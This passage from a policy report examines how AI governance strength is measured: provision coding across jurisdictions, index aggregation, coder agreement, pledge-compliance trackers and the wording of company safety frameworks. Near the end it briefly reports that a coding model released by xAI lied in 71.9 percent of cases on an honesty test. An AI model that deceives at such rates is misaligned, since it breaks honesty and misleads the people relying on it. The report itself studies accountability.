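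Prabhakar and colleagues defend equal weights as a transparent starting point that stops evaluators from adjusting the formula to favour a particular country. They also advise readers to look at the category scores before the total. This is good advice, because the total would show almost nothing about whether a portfolio binds anyone. Evaluators interested in frontier developers could use different weights, as long as they choose them before scoring and also report the result with equal weights.

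The anchors work well for the EU's act and Singapore's framework, but other instruments fit them badly. Japan's AI Promotion Act is primary legislation, yet it has no fines or criminal penalties for companies. The government can request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose misuse. The act clearly falls short of a 5, but one evaluator might give it a 4 because they count public disclosure as a legal consequence, and another might give it a 2 because companies can ignore the guidance without being fined.

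The top anchor also rewards breadth, which is a poor fit for frontier AI. A law that put strict duties on five companies would fail the test of "broad applicability across relevant sectors", even if those companies trained every frontier model. The rubric also leaves out state and provincial law unless the evaluator declares otherwise, so by default California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would add nothing to the American score.

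Some other sub-criteria come closer to measuring stringency. On independent audits, for example, a portfolio gets a 1 if it doesn't mention them, a 2 if it encourages them, and a 5 if it mandates them for all high-risk applications and strongly encourages them for others. This scale ranks portfolios by how much they require, but it doesn't account for what developers already do.

### Coding one provision at a time

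Schwab and colleagues chose a much smaller unit, the individual provision, which is usually one section of a law or document. They studied nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union, all of which they call "AI middle powers" because none hosts a frontier developer. The United States and China are therefore excluded. The study covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, and it looks for provisions in four areas:

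- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Five researchers divided the jurisdictions among themselves and searched official sources with a fixed set of terms. They included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, or if its provisions addressed risks specific to these models, such as loss of human control. They excluded companies' voluntary commitments and anything on defence or national security. By 30 July 2026, they had collected 101 instruments.

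For each provision, the coding records who has the duty (for example the provider of a model, a company that deploys it, or a public authority), what kind of verb expresses the duty, and what legal status the instrument has. It records the verb and the legal status separately because a voluntary guideline can use the word "must". A "should" counts as enforceable soft law if the body that issued the text has enforcement powers, and as a plain recommendation otherwise.

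Further questions depend on the area. For example, a duty to report serious incidents needs four elements: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector tell firms to report immediately to their supervisor if an AI incident might escalate into systemic risk. This provision has two of the four elements, the recipient and the trigger. "Immediately" is not a fixed deadline, and the guidelines are voluntary and set no consequence for failing to report.

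The researchers also entered a "confirmed absence" when they completed the search in an area and found nothing, and marked the coverage as uncertain when they could not complete it. South Africa is the extreme case, with no provision in any of the four areas. The only candidate, a draft national policy, was withdrawn in April 2026. In an ordinary policy database, South Africa would look the same as a country that nobody had checked.

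Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that a confirmed absence is only as reliable as the search. The total of 205 absences can't be the number of gaps in national coverage, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations. Presumably the researchers recorded absences for individual instruments, so a country that publishes many narrow documents would collect many absences.

### Many provisions, few binding duties

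The results at first suggest broad agreement among governments. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas. The paper's conclusion gives the number as fifteen, possibly because Taiwan has evaluation provisions in the summary table but none according to the text. Eleven jurisdictions cover all four areas if France and Germany get credit for EU law.

The agreement is much weaker when legal force is considered. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law, and the European Union (26) and Brazil (18) have more than half of these. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, counting the United Arab Emirates, whose only two apply in a financial free zone in Dubai. Coverage is also thinner if the test is having more than one provision in every area. Only five jurisdictions meet it: the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan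 and Brazil.

The wording of the provisions gives a different impression from their legal status:

| Type of wording | Provisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Should", from a body without enforcement powers | 126 | 33% |
| "Must" | 94 | 25% |
| "Shall not" or similar | 64 | 17% |
| "Should", from a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
| Standing duties of public institutions | 27 | 7% |
| Duties to report | 9 | 2% |
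| "May" | 7 | 2% |

The "must" and "shall not" provisions alone make up 41 percent of the total, almost twice the share of provisions that are in binding law. Most of the "must" provisions are in texts that create no enforceable duty. A coder who judged obligation by verbs, as a simple text-analysis program might, would substantially overestimate how much of this material is law.

For frontier developers, the most relevant area is evaluation, because it covers the testing of models. Here the number of provisions falls steeply at each step from text to duty:

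| Evaluation and verification | Provisions |
|---|---|
| All provisions found | 136 |
| In binding law | 6 |
| In binding law and requiring someone to carry out an evaluation | 4 |
| In binding law and requiring it of whoever built the model | 2, or perhaps 1 |

One of the last two is certainly Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about the other. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but their detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's act as imposing one. Either way, about 98 or 99 percent of the evaluation provisions put no binding duty on the model's developer.

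The evaluation provisions are also often thin in content. Ninety of the 136 allow or require self-assessment, and 30 allow or require an independent third party (some offer a choice). Safety testing is the most common method, with 21 provisions, but most of these don't specify a threshold or a benchmark, so a developer could run almost any test and claim to have complied. Only two provisions in the study mention tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model increases a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. One is in the EU's code of practice and the other in the UK AI Security Institute's description of its own approach.

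Other areas have similar gaps. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how people use a system and only 24 concern what a system can do. A regulator can test for a capability before release but can detect a banned use only after it happens. More than half the prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach, and the absolute bans are the worst, with 27 of 39 naming no way to detect one. Only three of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents combine a deadline with a consequence. Two of those are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazil's courts.

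The same data make it possible to compare volume with strength directly:

| | Instruments | Provisions | Binding provisions | Any binding duty on a model's developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 | No |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 | No |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 | Yes |
| Israel | 3 | 8 | 0 | No |

None of the United Kingdom's 12 binding provisions puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. All of them are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing. Yet the UK would rank far ahead of South Korea in a count of documents or provisions, and ahead by 12 to 8 in a count of binding provisions. The last column is the most informative, and filling it in requires reading each provision to see whom it binds.

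Counting provisions has some of the same weaknesses as counting laws. The researchers usually made one record per section, so splitting a section in two would usually create an extra provision. Schwab and colleagues warn that the number of provisions shows where the text is dense, not where the duties are strong. The 22 percent therefore depends partly on drafting habits, but no plausible change in how governments divide up their documents would turn two evaluation duties on developers into many.

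### Adding the scores up

Several scores are hard to show on a map or in a ranking, so index-makers usually combine them into one number. The way they combine the scores can reverse the result.

Take an invented example with two countries. One has published ten guidance papers, and the other has passed one statute. A coder scores each text from 0 to 1 on obligation, specificity and enforcement:

| | Obligation | Specificity | Enforcement | Average | Product |
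|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each guidance paper | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| The statute | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

If the index-maker averages the three scores for each text and then adds up the averages, the country with ten papers scores higher than the country with the statute, 2.33 to 0.77. Four papers would have been enough to put it ahead. If the index-maker multiplies the three scores instead of averaging them, the country with the statute scores higher, 0.42 to 0.

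Scoring a rule involves two separate decisions, the first of which is how to combine the properties of a single text. Averaging them assumes that one property can substitute for another, so a very specific text can make up for having no enforcement. Multiplying them assumes that every property is indispensable, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. The four-part test for incident reporting also treats every element as indispensable, since Schwab and colleagues hold that a duty missing any one of them can't be enforced in practice.

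The other decision is how to combine texts. Summing assumes that each document adds something new, which is doubtful when ten papers repeat the same advice. Taking the average per text, or only the strongest text, would have favoured the statute by 0.77 to 0.23 without any multiplication. Schwab and colleagues use the strongest text in their overview, where each entry describes a country's most legally forceful instrument in that area. Prabhakar and colleagues instead have an evaluator give the whole portfolio one score on each sub-criterion, so an eleventh paper on the same subject raises the score only if it adds something the first ten lacked. They then average across criteria, so strength in one can offset weakness in another.

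Averaging scores like these is harder to justify than it looks. Prabhakar and colleagues note that their scores put the anchors in order but don't establish equal distances between them. An average treats a move from 1 to 2 on legal force as equal to a move from 3 to 4, though the first means replacing a strategy with voluntary guidelines and the second can mean creating a legal duty where there was none.

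Multiplying the scores has problems too. In the example, the ten papers total zero only because the coder gave each one zero for enforcement. If the coder had given each 0.05 instead, they would have totaled 0.05, still far below the statute. But if companies in that country treat official guidance as an order, a better-informed coder might score each paper 0.8 on obligation and 0.5 on enforcement. Each paper would then score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the ten would total 2.0, compared with 0.42 for the statute.

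Abbott and colleagues instead rank combinations roughly by obligation first, then delegation, then precision, and they warn against treating the ranking as strict. For example, they see no general answer to whether a vague but binding treaty is more legalized than a detailed, nonbinding plan with an agency to carry it out.

The properties can also work against each other. *The Concept of International Delegation*, an article on how states hand authority to international bodies, observes that precision indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation. A detailed rule leaves a court or an agency less to decide. When governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States pressed for precise definitions of each crime to limit the court's authority. An AI law that replaced "adequate testing" with a fixed list of tests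 would likewise be more precise but give the regulator less discretion. Whether that made the law stronger would depend on how good the list was and how quickly it went out of date. Adding the scores for precision and delegation together would hide this trade-off.

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Zhang and Khanam (2026) built a text-based index by scoring 72 policy documents from eight jurisdictions on six dimensions, then compared the scores with measures of each jurisdiction's AI sector. No single dimension was necessary or sufficient for a strong sector, but pro-innovation framing combined with regulatory substance was consistently associated with high private investment in AI. This supports considering the dimensions together, at least when the outcome is investment. The finding has little bearing on whether the rules constrain developers, because investment can be high whether rules are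 strict, lax, or unenforced.

To show how far a rule constrains developers, it is best to publish its scores separately, or to combine them with a formula in which high scores elsewhere can't make up for a missing essential element. A single total is convenient, but in the invented example it mostly reflects the choice of formula.

### Coders disagree

Scoring a rule's strength requires judgement, so another coder might give different scores. The standard check is to have two people score the same texts separately, then calculate how much more often they agree than they would by chance.

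Raw agreement can be badly misleading here, because most AI policies lack most of the features that a coder looks for. Suppose two coders check 100 provisions for a penalty. Each finds one in ten provisions, but never in the same ones. They agree on the 80 provisions where neither found a penalty, which sounds respectable. But two coders who each answered "no penalty" 90 percent of the time at random would be expected to agree on 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

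kappa = (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these coders did slightly worse than chance. For scores from 1 to 5, Prabhakar and colleagues recommend a weighted version, which treats 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. They want evaluators to calculate it before discussing their differences and to keep the original scores on file. They also advise against treating small gaps between countries as meaningful until someone has calculated it, which nobody has yet done for their rubric.

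Schwab and colleagues don't report an agreement statistic either. They assigned each jurisdiction to one researcher, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between coders. They had outside experts check the findings for every jurisdiction, through interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest. These checks are good for catching a missing law or a misread clause, but less good for revealing that one coder was stricter than another, because an expert on Peru has little reason to look at how someone else coded Singapore.

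Claude Opus also found candidate provisions or proposed codes for 471 of the 587 records, which include the confirmed absences, and a researcher then checked each against the original text. This makes a project of this size feasible for five people in under two months. But a researcher who reviews a suggestion is not judging independently, and would probably agree with the model more often than someone starting from a blank form. Double-coding a random sample by hand would show how much this matters.

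The uncertainty affects some findings more than others. Coders can usually look up whether a text is a statute or a guideline, so they are unlikely to disagree much about the 22 percent figure. It is harder to decide whether an article applies to the company that built a model, as the two treatments of South Korea's Article 30 show. A single judgement of this kind determines whether the EU is alone among the twenty jurisdictions in the study.

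### Weights and categories reflect priorities

A researcher's priorities can affect a score through the weights, but the choice of what to look for may affect it more. Schwab and colleagues based their definitions and their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, then found that the EU covers those areas most completely. They acknowledge that the framework's origin partly explains this finding. A framework built from Chinese regulations, with categories for content labelling and algorithm registration, would presumably have ranked the same jurisdictions differently.

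Researchers can at least test how much such choices affect the results. Schwab and colleagues suspected that their sample might exaggerate how often governments regulate outputs and uses instead of models. Twelve instruments had qualified only because they defined a subclass such as generative AI by what it produces. When the researchers removed those twelve, which contain 12 percent of the provisions, a somewhat larger share of the remaining provisions targeted models, but the main findings held. Prabhakar and colleagues call for the same kind of test with alternative weights once someone has scored full portfolios.

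### Strict texts without enforcement, and soft texts with it

A high score for enforceability means only that the text provides for enforcement. Schwab and colleagues recorded 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI and coded each body's legal powers, but not its staff, budget or technical skill. About half have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 created specifically for AI do, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but of these bodies only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and can't compel a company to change one.

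Coding can detect these gaps on paper, but it misses the opposite case, in which companies obey a text that looks weak. Japan has no binding provision in the study, but according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed, companies there understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI creates no legally enforceable duty, but suppliers have to meet its testing requirements to get the contract. Guidance from the United Arab Emirates' central bank is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

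The separate code for enforceable soft law captures some of this. Financial regulators are the clearest case, and four of their documents contain 15 of the 55 provisions with that code. But the code depends on the issuing body's formal powers, so it misses influence that comes from custom or purchasing. Schwab and colleagues concede that they could not have identified the Japanese pattern from documents alone. They interviewed experts on only three jurisdictions, so they may have missed similar patterns elsewhere.

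These examples are a serious objection to scoring every nonbinding text as zero, but weaker evidence that soft law constrains frontier developers. The organisations that complied were banks, government suppliers and commercial websites, and the banks and suppliers needed a licence or contract from the body that issued the guidance. A frontier developer in California needs neither from most of the governments in the study. An expert on Canada told the researchers that the country's voluntary AI code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

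Nearly all frontier developers are based in the United States and China, so those two governments have the most direct power over them. Schwab and colleagues leave both countries out, and Prabhakar and colleagues include them but have not scored either.

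## Do AI companies keep the voluntary pledges they sign?

Strength coding shows how much a pledge requires, but not whether companies do it. Regulators check compliance with laws but not with voluntary pledges, so academics, campaigners and journalists have built trackers to monitor the pledges. Most of their work concerns the 2023 White House commitments, the 2024 Seoul commitments, and an accord on AI in elections that 27 technology companies signed in February 2024.

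### How a commitment tracker works

To track whether companies keep a pledge, researchers split its text into yes-or-no questions, search for evidence on each one, score every company and add up the points. Writing the questions is often the hardest step, because the people who draft pledges rarely word them to be easy to check.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed tracker. It scores all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments: the original seven, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It splits the eight commitments into 30 items, each taken word for word from the text.

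One item commits companies to empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. The wording is too vague to check directly, so Wang and colleagues wrote a test. To pass, a company has to name such a team and show in its documents that the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed.

The researchers used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as policies, technical reports and blog posts, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and also ran an automated web search for each company and item. Two of the researchers then independently scored each of the 480 company-item pairs 1 or 0, with a source and a quotation to justify the score, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

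The two scorers agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6 percent. About half of the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa would therefore be roughly

(0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.5,

or halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For such vague material this is respectable, but it means that the scorers initially disagreed on 117 pairs, more than seven per company. Small gaps in the results should not be taken seriously.

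### Half marks on the White House commitments

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 52 percent, according to the published abstract. (The full text gives slightly higher figures, but the scores it lists for the sixteen companies average 52.5.) OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single item, which is well within the range of the scorers' disagreements. The gap between the top four companies and the bottom six is much too large for those disagreements to explain. However, Apple had only five months between signing and the cutoff, while every other company had more than fifteen.

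Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. This commitment has three items: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three, Google and Amazon got one each, and the other eleven got none. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider threat programme. The next lowest average, 34 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws.

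### Three readings of the Seoul pledge

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Observers can judge the result by counting the signatories, counting the published frameworks, or grading each company against what it promised.

By METR's latest count, from December 2025, 20 companies had signed and 12 had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR doesn't count either document.

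METR warns that listing a document does not endorse its substance, but it has also recorded which elements each framework contains. Checking the twelve frameworks for the thresholds and halting conditions that the Seoul pledge calls for reduces the number further:

| Seoul signatories, December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the pledge | 20 |
| Published a safety framework | 12 |
| Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
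| Framework also has conditions for halting deployment and for halting development | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Even this number may be out of date. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, according to a panel of outside reviewers, the first four had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

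The third assessment is the Seoul tracker from The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to put safety ahead of profit. The Midas Project divides the pledge into five components and gives each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade. In February 2025, just after the deadline, it found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

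The other six companies fulfilled every component, but none got better than a B-. The grades reflect the quality of the frameworks as well as their existence, and The Midas Project judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company. Readers therefore can't tell from the grade alone whether a company broke its promise or kept it with a poor document. These six are not the same six as in the table, because the tracker lists Meta among the ten that fell short.

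Counting frameworks has the opposite problem, because a late or thin document counts as much as any other. METR's total of twelve includes xAI. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in The Midas Project's newsletter, xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months later.

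These figures are all accurate but measure different things, so a minister could cite the 20 signatures to praise the summit and a critic could cite the six Fs. The count of twelve frameworks is probably the most useful of the simple figures, because anyone can verify it and then read the documents.

### The election accord

The companies that signed the AI Elections Accord in Munich made eight promises about deceptive AI content in elections, such as to detect it, label it and teach the public about it. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) checked what they had reported. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, looked at three opportunities the companies had to report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and its own request in December.

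About 85 percent of the companies gave the senator some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the website, and twelve answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments.

This figure is the share of promises that companies wrote something about, not the share they kept. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) took the companies' statements as true and did not check them against outside sources. It rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, and 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings were given because a company had not filed a report.

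Google's ratings depended heavily on what it wrote in each reply. In its update for the website, Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the researchers rated its commitment to educating the public as partly met. In its letter to Senator Warner, Google described election information panels and €25 million for media literacy programmes, and the researchers rated the same commitment as met. When ratings differed, they used each company's best rating from the three occasions, which is fair to companies but favours those that reply more often.

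### When silence counts as failure

The White House scores also depend on what companies choose to publish. Companies promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments, which accounts for seven of the 30 scored items. On the other 23, a company could keep its promises, publish nothing about them and score zero.

This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Some companies also need permission to disclose what they share with governments. Wang and colleagues accept both points but note that at least one company documented each of the three security measures, so the others could probably say more without putting their weights at risk. The 17 percent is best read as the share of promised security measures that companies have publicly documented, not as an estimate of how many they have in place.

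The scores can be too generous as well as too harsh, because a published document doesn't prove good conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues point out, end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, because the pledge gives no guidance on how to weigh such steps against contrary behaviour.

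A company's conduct can also change after the cutoff. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a key safety report, apparently violating both its White House and Seoul promises. Google's score of 77 percent doesn't cover that release because it is based on the flagship model Google had at the end of 2024. When a promise applies to every major release, compliance has to be checked again each time.

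### Easy points and vague promises

Every item is worth one point, so detecting insider threats, which takes sustained work and money, counts as much as reporting what models can do, which companies have good commercial reasons to do anyway. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do. All sixteen also got the point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up.

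The number of items per commitment also weights the score, though less visibly. Public reporting has seven items and model weight security has three, so a company that published thorough reports but left its model weights unprotected would get more than twice as many points from those two commitments as a company that did the reverse. Anyone worried about the theft of a dangerous model would want security to count for more than reporting.

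Companies earned some points without doing anything. The highest-scoring commitment, at 92 percent, was provenance, which means marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Eight of the sixteen companies don't make models that produce audio or images, but each got the full four points. Excluding those 32 points would lower the overall average only from 52.5 to 49 percent, but some companies would lose much more. One with 11 of the 30 points would drop to 7 of 26, or from 37 to 27 percent. The Brennan Center handled this better by marking such commitments "not applicable". For example, it did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive election videos.

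Vague wording is harder to correct for. The companies that signed the White House pledge promised incentives for outsiders to report flaws, and most already ran bug bounties, which pay people who find security holes. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, found that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that even a bounty excluding many problems with the models themselves "arguably complies".

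Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by writing stricter tests, which is why the average score for this commitment is so low. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as proof of compliance, but the researchers withheld a point because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. That seems a sensible reading of a pledge about AI, though Salesforce could reply that it did not break the promise it signed and only failed a test that academics wrote two years later.

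Breaches are easier to see when promises are precise. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and that xAI argued the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If a company with no numerical limit had released the same model, no one could have pointed to a broken promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, found that vague wording made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

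### Whether the pledges changed anything

The White House scores measure whether companies did what they pledged, not whether the pledges changed what they did. Wang and colleagues used an automated search for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a testing programme that began that March would earn the point, even though the first seven companies did not sign until July.

The scores may also partly reflect what companies were already doing before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged less than 45 percent. Both groups had over fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited the first group's business better. The White House negotiated the July text with those seven companies, and the later signatories accepted essentially the same commitments. Some of the later signatories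 barely develop models of their own, so a promise to protect unreleased model weights required little of them.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged about 40 percent. Membership directly helped companies earn one of the 30 points, which can't explain a gap of more than ten points. The members are also the larger developers, with more staff to do the work and write about it. We can't tell from the scores whether the gap comes from membership, more work or more reporting, and only companies that signed the pledge were scored.

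There is better evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect, at least on whether companies publish safety frameworks. METR's first review of these frameworks, three months after the summit, covered three, and by December 2025 there were twelve. xAI's draft came out in the month of the deadline and was full of placeholders, which strongly suggests that xAI published it because of the deadline. Some of the later frameworks may owe more to the EU's code and California's SB 53, which both arrived in 2025. Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company changed how it tests or releases models.

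Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, for instance six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate how much the commitments changed their behavior, but a dated account of their practices before and after signing would give outsiders something to check. Anthropic already publishes a page that matches each of its commitments to actions it has taken, which makes checking easier but doesn't prove that the actions are sufficient.

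### The case for voluntary pledges

Companies generally say they keep their pledges. In an email to the Brennan Center, Schrantz (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that the company had tested its Nova models extensively in-house, had worked with other companies on attacks involving chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and put invisible watermarks in the images and videos the models generate. These claims are specific, and outsiders could test at least the one about watermarks.

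Google sent the Brennan Center a longer reply, organised by commitment. It listed new testing teams, a $10 million fund for safety research and improvements to its watermarking tool. It also cited its signature of the Seoul commitments as evidence that it had kept its White House promise to share information, and cited the election accord for its promise on provenance. When the accord came out, the Brennan Center observed that many of its promises resembled ones that half of the signatories had already made to the White House. A volume count would include each of them as a new commitment.

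Other companies object to the standards. Mistral told Axios that a different scorecard, the AI Safety Index, penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls that suit their own use. This is a reasonable objection to a checklist designed around companies that run their models on their own servers, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not, by December 2025, published the framework it promised at Seoul.

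Defenders of pledges argue that they can be useful even if companies don't keep them perfectly. Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. An Amazon executive called them a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* argues that announcing a good practice can also make a company more likely to carry it out, partly because it draws attention to the practice.

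The prototype argument has held up well, since SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code all build on the voluntary frameworks. Gallagher agrees that the laws came about this way but considers it a weakness, because legislators adopted an arrangement in which companies write their own standards and judge their own performance. A pledge can be a useful draft for a law even if it constrains companies poorly while it is voluntary. Chris Painter of METR made a similar point to Transformer in 2024, saying that voluntary testing could not be relied on indefinitely and that outside assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

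The evidence that pledges spread good practice quickly is more mixed. Of the eight White House signatories that make audio or image models, six sit on the steering committee of the main industry standard for labelling such content, and the eight averaged 84 percent on provenance even without the free points. A shared technical standard helps all of them and gives them something definite to adopt. Practices that are expensive, secret or awkward for a company have spread much less, judging by what companies disclose.

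### Which trackers are still running

Most of the detailed checks were one-off projects. Wang and colleagues' evidence stops at the end of 2024, so their scores cover none of the frontier models released since. The Brennan Center published its results in February 2025. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted that the election accord has expired. The Midas Project's website still listed the Seoul tracker as part of its work in March 2026, but the grades quoted above date from February 2025.

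METR still updates its index of company policies, which by November 2026 included five versions of Anthropic's policy from that year. The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, and added several cases in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the latest edition of a recurring scorecard, but it grades companies' general safety practices rather than compliance with a single pledge.

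The trackers still being maintained mostly cover the companies' own frameworks, which makes sense because these contain more specific promises than the White House text did. But companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, so anyone checking compliance in late 2026 has to establish which version of a promise was in force when a company released a model.

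## How demanding are companies' own safety frameworks, and do they last?

A company that writes its own safety framework decides how demanding to make it and can weaken it later. Two frameworks that count equally in a tally may therefore differ in what they require and for how long. Several groups have scored how demanding the frameworks are. There has been much less work on how long the demands last, though most of the documents needed to measure this are public.

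### What a demanding framework contains

A framework is useful to outsiders if they can predict from it what the company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. For that, it needs a measurable threshold, a required response when a model crosses it, a named person or body with the power to stop a release, and a check by someone outside the company.

An invented clause with all four might read as follows. If a model helps untrained people complete more than 30 percent of the steps in a test on making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until outside testers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. The board's safety committee can block the release. Each year an independent auditor publishes a report on whether the company followed the rule, and the company may not edit the report.

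Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, and none contains a clause this definite. The closest threshold is OpenAI's for AI that improves itself, which covers a model that delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. No company gives a figure for how well its safeguards must work, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

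The required responses are also loose. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its highest capability level, but its framework doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A Meta model would not meet that test if a rival's model already offered the same help.

Companies differ in who can stop a release. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to train or deploy models. At Naver, a South Korean company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Nine of the twelve companies score zero for having an executive in charge of risk.

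Outside checks are the weakest element. G42 promises an external audit every year. Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review would not assess whether its process had kept anyone safe. All twelve companies score zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, but that people question both the field's independence and the state of its science.

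### "Will" and "may"

Whether a company can break a promise at all often depends on the verb. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found several changes like these:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, revising its case that a model is safe | "will be updated through red-teaming" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
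| xAI, alerting law enforcement | Will notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | Commits to it | May give outside testers unredacted documents |

Google DeepMind could comply fully with its later promise without ever revising its safety case, which would have broken the earlier one. xAI could likewise keep its promise without ever shutting down a dangerous system, because it says only that it "may temporarily" do so if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", and xAI decides whether they are.

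Companies have a legitimate reason to word their frameworks loosely. They are making rules for models that don't exist yet, using tests that may turn out to be poor, and a rigid promise could commit them to the wrong safeguard. But unless an auditor can see what a company actually does, outsiders have only the wording to judge by. Stelling and colleagues accept that such an auditor could make up for loose wording, and they give credit for this in some of their criteria.

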